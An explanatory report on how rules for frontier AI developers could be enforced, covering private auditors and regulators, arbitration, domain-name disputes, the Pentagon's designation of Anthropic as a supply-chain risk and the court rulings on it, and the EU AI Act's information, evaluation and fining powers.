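If a registered auditor approves controls it never inspected, anyone can report it to the Government Operations Agency under AB 1405, and the agency may investigate. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. It can also refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. For accountants, the agency instead notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers. SB 813 requires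 the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation to take account of material misrepresentations in audit reports.

Neither Act sets a fine for a false audit. The attorney general would have to sue under another law, such as the state's ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices. From 2029, though, removal from the registry would be a serious sanction, because the auditor could no longer lawfully sell covered audits.

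A false audit may be harder to discover than to punish, because the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, which has little reason to complain if the report is too favorable. AB 1405 relies partly on the auditor's employees to report violations. It forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting or to retaliate against those who do, and it requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years.

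### How far FINRA's sanctions go

California's auditors cannot punish a developer, but American law lets a private body punish firms in the securities industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that regulates stockbrokers. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join it. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and brings charges before its own hearing panels. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from working for any member. An expelled firm generally cannot keep dealing with the public, so expulsion resembles losing a state licence.

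The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A firm that loses before a hearing panel can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce FINRA's sanctions, and it can also discipline FINRA.

FINRA's power over its members comes from their need to remain members. It can demand documents and testimony from them and expel those who refuse, but it cannot subpoena outsiders. FINRA expelled the brokerage Fiero Brothers, barred its owner from the industry and fined them $1 million, which they did not pay. In Fiero v. FINRA (2011), a federal appeals court in New York held that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money. The firm and its owner were already out of the industry, so FINRA could not use the threat of expulsion to make them pay. A private AI regulator with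 similar powers could collect fines from a developer that wanted to keep its certificate, but not from one that was leaving the scheme.

### The American limits on delegation

A private regulator may need a public agency's approval even to expel a member. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, was already fighting an expulsion order when FINRA accused it of violating a related order to stop certain practices. FINRA began an expedited proceeding that could have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled in Alpine Securities v. FINRA that the proceeding could continue, but that FINRA could not put an expulsion into effect until the SEC had reviewed it or the time to ask for review had run out.

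The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far the federal government can give governmental power to private bodies. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices but a public commission had the final say. The private body must therefore be subordinate to a public one. The court found that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA was not subordinate when it expelled a firm before any SEC review.

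The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It did not decide that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional, and it did not block smaller sanctions. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

Later that month the Supreme Court decided FCC v. Consumers' Research, a challenge to a federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company runs the fund and makes the financial projections that help determine how much telecommunications firms must pay. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the company only gave advice and the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions. The Court then told appeals courts to reconsider two conflicting rulings on a private horse-racing authority. One had held that Congress gave the authority too much enforcement power, even though the Federal Trade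 Commission could review its sanctions after the fact.

Congress could probably let private AI regulators draft standards, inspect developers and propose penalties, if a federal agency had the final say. Emergency powers are more difficult. A private regulator that found a developer starting a dangerous training run would want to stop it within hours, but Alpine suggests that a shutdown order might have to wait for the agency if the damage to the company would be irreparable. The agency would then need enough expertise to review such an order quickly, or to issue it itself. (California's laws raise a separate question, because state constitutions set their own limits on what a state legislature may delegate.)

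### The Meroni doctrine

European law has a similar limit on delegation, with a different origin. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steel companies a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled the demand. The court held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" whose use it could supervise against objective criteria, not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

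The doctrine still applies, but the Court has relaxed it for public agencies. In 2014 the Court let the European Securities and Markets Authority keep a power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies. The legislation closely defined the conditions for using the power, and the Court noted that the authority was an EU body rather than a private one.

Under the American doctrine, whether a task can be delegated to a private body depends mainly on whether a public agency can overrule that body. Under Meroni, it also depends on how much discretion the task requires. A European private auditor could probably check whether a developer had completed a list of tests, but deciding how much risk of a biological attack society should accept would require much more discretion. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose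 AI model (one that can perform many tasks and be built into many products), but the Commission itself decides on fines. Meroni limits what EU institutions may delegate, while national governments that use private inspectors have to look to their own constitutions.

### What a state cannot hand over

A constitution may forbid a delegation that would work in practice. FINRA could have expelled Alpine the same day, and other brokers would have obeyed. The D.C. Circuit stopped the expulsion for legal reasons, and a country with a different constitution might allow it. The FINRA cases are therefore good evidence about American law but poor evidence about what private bodies can do.

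A state can in practice delegate almost any enforcement task, but only the state can make the compulsion lawful. Private bailiffs in England seize debtors' goods, and private companies run prisons in several countries. The bailiff acts under a court's authority, and if a debtor bars the door, the bailiff can call on that authority and, if necessary, the police. A private creditor who forced his way in would be committing a crime.

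A state also has to keep control over the private bodies it licenses, including the power to revoke a corrupt auditor's licence without the auditor's consent. If the state licensed a second private body to supervise the first, someone would still need the power to revoke the second body's licence.

### Capture, lenient auditors and conflicts of interest

The usual objection to private regulators is that their income comes from the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark accept that a regulator might help a company cheat to keep it as a client. Their main answer is that the government would check results and threaten the regulator's licence. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose one another. An agency could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies.

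The last of these arguments is weak for frontier AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so the government might have to supervise as many regulators as there are developers, and each regulator might depend on one or two clients. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market of two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators.

Hadfield and Clark also discuss two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, private credit rating agencies gave good ratings to very risky securities. Hadfield and Clark blame the lack of formal government oversight and the agencies' protection from liability for bad ratings. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. Government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the oversight was inadequate. Independent regulators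 would be an improvement on a company certifying its own aircraft, but the government would still have to pay for the supervision, and Hadfield and Clark admit that their model cannot supply the political will to do so.

A developer might also look for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government. This is plausible for self-driving cars, where crashes are frequent enough to compare one regulator's clients with another's, but much less plausible for a catastrophe that has never happened. A lenient regulator and a strict one could both report zero biological attacks for years, so the government would have to judge the quality of their tests instead.

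Ball relies on a shared loss of protection to deter lenient certification. If a lenient body overlooks a developer's failings and a disaster follows, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and all its clients lose their safe harbour. Careful developers would therefore avoid a body with a poor reputation. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission might be unwilling to use it against a body with many clients. If one body certified half the industry, revoking its licence would expose many innocent companies to lawsuits.

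Conflicts of interest can affect individual auditors as well as their firms. Much of the expertise is in the AI companies, so Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards of private bodies, or capping their share of the staff. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work and from assigning anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text only forbids individuals to seek or accept one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the developer immediately afterward.

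Leicht's main objection would remain even if every auditor were honest. He argues that private governance of the kind Ball proposes acts mostly after the harm, and that no one ever stops a reckless company. A developer that expects its next model to transform the world may not care about a lawsuit years later. Ball describes his scheme as preventive because developers must meet the standards and pass annual audits to keep their protection. That may work for developers that value the protection, but one that cares more about its next model can give up the certificate and carry on. A compulsory system like Hadfield and Clark's could require approval before release, if the government were prepared to act against a developer that released a model without it.

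Newsom's order gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send him recommendations on stronger measures, developed with national experts. These were to cover placing IVOs inside frontier companies to verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments, as well as a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. An embedded auditor could confirm that the switch worked and might be the first to see a need for it. If the developer refused to use it, the auditor would need a public official with the authority to order the shutdown and the means to carry it out.

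## Resolving disputes

A developer that refuses to switch off a model will usually have an argument for keeping it on. It may say that the auditor misread a test, or that nothing in the contract allows the auditor to demand a shutdown. To settle the dispute, someone has to bring the parties in, find the facts, decide who is right, and carry out the decision.

How much compulsion these steps need depends on who is in dispute. Two companies with a contract have often agreed in advance on who will settle their disputes. People harmed by a model may never have dealt with its developer. A state may be both the developer's customer and its regulator, and it also controls the police. The table assumes that one side keeps refusing to cooperate.

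| Step | Companies with an arbitration clause | A developer and strangers | A developer and a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the parties in | No compulsion, because both agreed in advance | Compulsion, unless the developer has agreed to arbitrate with strangers | The state's own law, or a treaty, must allow the claim |
| Finding the facts | Compulsion for evidence that outsiders hold | Compulsion for most of the evidence | A court order, if officials withhold records |
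| Deciding | No compulsion | No compulsion, but only courts set binding precedents | No compulsion, but a judge independent of the executive |
| Carrying out the decision | Compulsion, unless a third party controls what the loser must give up | Usually compulsion | Officials who obey the court |

### An arbitration from clause to payment

Suppose that a developer in California rents computing time from a cloud company in Norway. Their contract lets outside testers examine every new model before release. It also sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore, where private judges accepted by both parties will make a binding decision. The developer then releases a model without letting the testers examine it.

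The cloud company files a claim with an arbitration institution. If the developer ignores it, the institution can appoint an arbitrator in the developer's place, and the case goes ahead. If the developer sues in California instead, the New York Convention normally requires the court to send the dispute to the arbitrators. More than 170 states belong to the convention, formally the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958). The developer consented to arbitration when it signed the contract and can't withdraw that consent once there is a dispute.

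Gathering evidence is harder. The arbitrators can order the developer to produce its test records, and if it refuses, they can infer that the records would hurt its case. They have no such power over a former safety engineer who never signed the contract. Arbitrators who sit in the United States can summon such a witness under the Federal Arbitration Act, and a federal court can compel her to attend. But in ZF Automotive v. Luxshare (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law on gathering evidence for foreign tribunals does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad. If the engineer lives in San Francisco, the arbitrators in Singapore may have to decide the case without her testimony.

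Arbitrators can decide a dispute without any power of compulsion. They apply the law that the parties chose and write an award, which might order the developer to admit the testers and pay $20 million. Like the merchant judges of Champagne, they have no bailiffs to enforce the award, but many losers pay anyway.

If this developer doesn't pay, the cloud company takes the award to a court in a country where the developer has property, probably the United States. Article III of the Convention, as reproduced by the UN trade body UNCTAD, requires each member state to recognise awards as binding and enforce them. The court does not rehear the case, and it must normally enforce the award even if the judge thinks the arbitrators misread the contract.

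The loser can resist only on the narrow grounds in Article V, and has to prove them, as Lexmea's *New York Convention (1958)* sets out. There are five:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- The loser did not receive proper notice or could not present its case.
- The arbitrators decided something that the parties had not submitted to them.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.
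- The award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where the arbitrators made it has annulled or suspended it.

The court may also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. Public policy could matter for AI safety agreements because the European Court of Justice, in Eco Swiss v. Benetton (1999), treated European competition rules as public policy in this sense. If several cloud companies agreed to boycott unsafe developers, and an arbitrator ordered one of them to honour the boycott, a European court might therefore refuse to enforce the award.

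The Convention does not cover awards that the enforcing state regards as domestic, according to *Court Decisions*, a commentary on how courts apply the Convention. Two Californian companies that arbitrate in San Francisco would rely on American arbitration law instead, and many disputes between frontier developers and their suppliers will be domestic in this way. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a party to the Convention, but its own statute lets its courts enforce foreign awards.

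The Norwegian company can choose among many states for help, but it needs one where the developer owns something worth seizing. The award of money is easier to enforce than the order to admit testers. A court can order a bank to pay from the developer's account, but testers depend on the developer's staff to open the systems and explain them. A court may have to threaten the developer with fines for contempt before its staff cooperate.

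### Domain names

Trademark owners have a private procedure that can usually conclude without a court. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the internet's naming system. In 1999 it adopted a dispute policy against cybersquatting, which means registering someone else's brand as a domain name to sell it to the owner or mislead the owner's customers.

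ICANN requires registrars, the companies that sell names ending in .com and similar suffixes, to write its dispute-resolution policy into every customer's contract. A trademark owner can therefore bring a complaint against a registrant it has never dealt with. It files the complaint with an approved provider such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that received more than 6,000 complaints in 2024. The registrar locks the name so the registrant cannot transfer it, and the registrant has 20 days to respond. A panel usually decides the case on documents alone. The trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith.

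A panel can order the registrar to cancel or transfer the name, but cannot award damages. The registrar waits ten business days and then changes the entry, whether or not the registrant cooperates. The registrant can stop the change by suing within those ten days, normally in a court where the registrar has its main office or where the registrant lives. The court can decide the case afresh, so the panel's decision is less final than an ordinary arbitration award. In 2000 a WIPO panel ordered the transfer of barcelona.com to the city council of Barcelona. The company that had registered the name sued in Virginia, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled for the company.

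A similar procedure for AI would need control over something that every developer depends on and that someone else can withdraw without entering the developer's premises. A cloud account comes fairly close, because a provider could write into its contracts that it will suspend a training run when a named panel tells it to, and could do so from its own offices. But changing a database entry settles a domain name dispute because the name exists only as that entry, whereas model weights are files that a developer can copy to its own machines and keep using without the cloud provider. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider that could play the registrar's role.

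The decisions would be harder as well. A domain-name panel answers three narrow questions, and a court can reverse a mistaken transfer with little harm done. A panel asked to stop a training run may have to test the model first, and a mistake could delay the developer by months. Allowing ten days to file a lawsuit would also be far too long if the model was dangerous.

### People who never signed anything

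Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a town's water supply. The water company has no contract with the developer, so no arbitrator has authority over both. The company could propose arbitration after the attack, but a developer that expects to lose has little reason to accept. The developer and its customers cannot solve the problem in their own contracts either, because they cannot sign away other people's rights.

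A developer could agree in advance to arbitrate with anyone who claims that its models harmed them. A cloud provider or insurer could require this promise, much as ICANN requires it from domain name registrants through their registrars. That would bring the developer into arbitration without a court. But the terms offered to victims would be those that suited the developer and its suppliers. The developer would probably want to limit the claims it accepted and the damages it could owe, and it could withdraw the offer for future incidents.

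A court with jurisdiction over the developer can summon it without any such promise. It can also compel evidence, which the water company needs more than a cloud provider does. A cloud provider has its own usage records and a contract that may give it access to more, while most of what the water company needs to prove is in the developer's files or in the memories of people who work there. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, despite its objections about users' privacy. An arbitrator could make such an order only against a company that had agreed to arbitrate, and would need a court to enforce it if the company disobeyed.

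Strangers may also need an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Damages are of little use to people who fear that a developer is about to release a model that could kill them. Many arbitration rules allow emergency orders, but these bind only the parties to the arbitration. In the United States, a federal injunction also binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it, and the judge can fine or jail those who do. This could include a cloud company that kept running a forbidden model for the developer.

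Finally, courts set precedent. If an appeals court rules that developers owe a duty of care to the victims of misuse, lower courts under it must follow the ruling, and every developer learns what the law requires. Courts in civil-law countries are usually less strictly bound but still give weight to higher courts' rulings. An arbitration award binds only the parties and is often confidential. Landes and Posner, in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), argued that private judges will produce too few precedents because the parties pay for the judge while everyone else can use the rule for free. A developer might prefer arbitration because losing there would not help the next victim's case.

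This is less of a problem for small, frequent disputes. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets up an intermediate system for them, covering decisions by online platforms to remove posts, leave them up or suspend accounts. A national regulator certifies private dispute bodies for up to five years, after checking their expertise and their independence from the platforms. A user can choose any certified body that covers the dispute. So can someone who reported a post and disagrees with the platform's response, even if they have no account with the platform.

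The platform must engage with the body in good faith, and it pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind either side, and the user can still go to court. The state therefore requires the platform to take part, but a private body decides the dispute. A regulator can act against a platform that refuses to take part, but not against one that takes part, loses and declines to carry out the decision.

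A similar body could hear complaints about wrongly suspended accounts or false statements by a chatbot about a person. Developers would receive many such complaints, so if the body published its results, it would soon be clear which developers ignored its decisions. It would be a poor forum for the water company, because a developer is unlikely to pay a very large sum on the recommendation of a body that has no power over it.

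### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most important dispute so far between a frontier developer and a state began over a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

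On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He also said the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal designations in March, under two procurement statutes.

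Anthropic challenged them on 9 March in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the two directives and one of the designations. The injunction left the Pentagon free to switch AI suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed a week later, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported. Anthropic challenged the other designation, issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), directly in the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

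Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that an official had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future update. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found only boilerplate statements that he had done so. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation became final, Michael told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

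Lin concluded that the national-security reasons were a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation annulled. But she rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favour of several agencies that had taken only interim measures or none.

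A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation two to one. As The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, that Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the statute in the Californian case requires the risk to come from an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. He found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had wanted to stop threats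 such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the designation.

The two rulings are formally compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the Californian conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges read the same events very differently, and the practical result favours the government, which "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, although the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

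On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, writing that the designation "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive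 in three major cases since 2018.

### Independence from the executive

The Pentagon had territorial authority over Anthropic, an American company, but it was also a party to the dispute. When Anthropic asked it to reconsider, it decided in June to leave the designation in force. That month the government also issued an order against two Claude models, so within half a year it had been Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and the source of new binding orders. A developer in this position needs a judge whom the officials on the other side cannot instruct or dismiss, which is why federal judges in the United States have life tenure.

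Independence also matters for finding the facts. The government had to give the Californian court the documents behind its decision. Their dates were among the strongest evidence against the government, because they showed that someone wrote the four pages after the announcement. An official inside the department could have read the same pages, but would have had good reason not to question the timing.

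Even an independent judge may defer to the executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government's side in Washington, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer has a point about expertise, because a judge is badly placed to predict how a model will behave in combat. But judges routinely decide whether an official invented his reasons, and if they defer on that too, a developer gains little from their independence.

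A court also depends on the executive to carry out its decisions. The marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which was defending the government in both cases. Lin noted that the government had complied with her preliminary injunction for more than five months, so enforcement of that order was never tested. Where officials ignore judges, a developer could win the same case and still be excluded.

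Private arbitration could have helped with part of the dispute. Congress allows federal agencies to agree to binding arbitration within limits, and an arbitrator with a security clearance could have interpreted the contract quickly. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on a disagreement over whether the restrictions barred Claude from an overseas military operation, a kind of question arbitrators answer well. But no arbitrator under that contract could have ruled on Trump's directive to every other agency, or protected contractors who wanted to keep using Claude for other customers.

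International arbitration offers judges whom neither side's government employs. Under many investment treaties, a state agrees in advance to arbitrate with investors from the other country, so a foreign developer could bring a claim without having a contract with the state. Anthropic could not use such a treaty against its home state. Arbitrators usually award money, and a state can refuse to pay. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia refused, and the shareholders have spent years searching for Russian property that courts in other countries will let them seize. Immunity protects embassies and much else that states own abroad.

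### Can a private body carry out its own decisions?

One argument is that private bodies can decide disputes but only a public body can carry out the decisions. The parties can ask anyone they trust to judge the facts and apply the rules. Enforcing the decision against a loser who refuses to comply means taking his money or property, or restricting what he does, and private people generally may not do this without consent. The Norwegian cloud company's case fits this argument, because private arbitrators decided it and the company then needed a court to collect the $20 million.

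Domain names are an exception to the argument. A registrar, which is a private company, can take a name away from a registrant who objects, and it needs no help from an official because it already controls the name. The registrant consented when he bought the name, but consent does not explain the difference. The developer in California also consented to arbitration when it signed its contract, and the cloud company still needed a court because the developer controls its own money.

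Courts can overrule the private system for domain-name disputes. A registrant can sue to stop a transfer, which delays it, and American law lets a trademark owner bypass the panels and sue over a .com name in Virginia, where the company that keeps the .com register is based. But this does not show that the system needs the state to carry out its decisions, since a transfer goes ahead if the registrant does not sue.

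The argument holds in a narrower form, in which a decision needs a public body to enforce it when nobody willing to follow it already controls what the loser has to give up. The other half of the argument, about private judges, also needs a limit, because they can decide only for those who have agreed to accept them, and most victims of an AI disaster will not have agreed.

A cloud company could carry out a private panel's decision against a developer that rents its computers, as a registrar does, if it were willing to lose the customer. But when the panel orders the developer to compensate a victim, such as a water company, the developer's bank will not transfer the money without the developer's instructions or a court order.

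## Fines, orders and criminal penalties

When a court makes a developer compensate a water company, it makes up for one victim's loss. A sanction is meant to make developers follow a rule, and an enforcer can impose one before anyone has suffered a loss. Who can impose a sanction depends largely on what the enforcer must control, which varies from one sanction to another.

### What the enforcer must control

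Withholding a benefit is the easiest sanction for a private body, because a chip maker or a trade club already controls what it withholds.

A private body can take a developer's money directly only if the developer has handed some over in advance. An AI safety club could make each member deposit $50 million with a bank, which would pay out when an agreed panel found a breach. Without a deposit, the club can threaten to expel a member that doesn't pay, as FINRA does, or it can sue. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum fixed in a contract if it is far larger than a reasonable estimate of the loss, because they regard it as a penalty. A cloud company that lost only some staff time when a developer skipped a test would struggle to collect $100 million, even if the developer had agreed to that sum in a contract. A legislature can set a fine without tying it to anyone's loss.

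Enforcing an order to stop requires control over the conduct or something it depends on. A cloud provider can enforce its own order by switching off the machines a developer rents. If the developer runs the model in its own data centre and refuses to obey a private panel's order, the order needs a court to enforce it, as an arbitration award does.

Private bodies have the least power when it comes to punishing individuals. A company can dismiss an engineer and a professional body can bar her from membership, but neither may imprison her. Imprisonment requires both the power to compel and a person within the enforcer's territory, as when Turkey tried Lieutenant Demons.

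Even a public body may lack some of these powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine AI companies and order them to act, but it can't imprison anyone.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act regulates the "providers" of general-purpose AI models, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

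The Commission's AI Office usually begins by talking to the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The European Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it may ask for the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

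The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the Board, which represents the member states, and may then ask for access to the model, including the source code. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to turn off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing.

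The Commission still depends on the provider to grant access to a model, however. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the AI Office may inspect company premises when it supervises certain AI systems, such as applications that a provider builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93, which deal with the models themselves, contain no similar power. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it but can't send inspectors into the data centre.

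The third power is to request measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". But the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

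Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A developer might challenge this power on the ground that the AI Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and that a power to block a product is neither. The Act's list of punishable conduct includes disobeying a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures, so the Commission would have to treat disobeying one as some other infringement.

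### The ceiling on fines

As a last step, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

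For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, 3 per cent is €9 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 5 per cent of its turnover. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion faces a ceiling of €1.2 billion. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

These are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Before deciding, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.

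The provider can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Orders can also be challenged, since Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* extends the Court's review to all Commission decisions under the Act. The review can overturn large fines, though it can take years. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Intel in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer chips.

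### Who collects

The Commission relies on national authorities to enforce its decisions ordering companies to pay, because it has no bailiffs of its own. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, these decisions are enforceable in the member states without a new trial. A national authority attaches an enforcement order after checking only that the decision is genuine. The Commission can then have the national authorities seize the company's property under the civil procedure rules that apply to other creditors. National courts hear complaints that the bailiffs acted improperly, but only the EU's own court can suspend enforcement.

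If a developer refused to pay a fine set by the Commission and had money in an Irish bank, Irish officials would take the money. The Commission and the Irish state are both public bodies, but only Ireland has enforcement officers on its territory. The Commission has five years to collect from the day its decision becomes final, and each attempt, by the Commission or by a member state at its request, restarts that period. This process works only if the developer has assets in the EU.

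### The first information requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in hacking incidents. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while the note on Mondaq gives the 29th. The later date can't be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. Mätzler was also well placed to know, since his law firm represents AI providers before the AI Office. The 29th may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions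 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The companies had to answer the requests, though there is also some confusion about this. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. But Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Virkkunen had said months earlier that the requests would be binding, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported.

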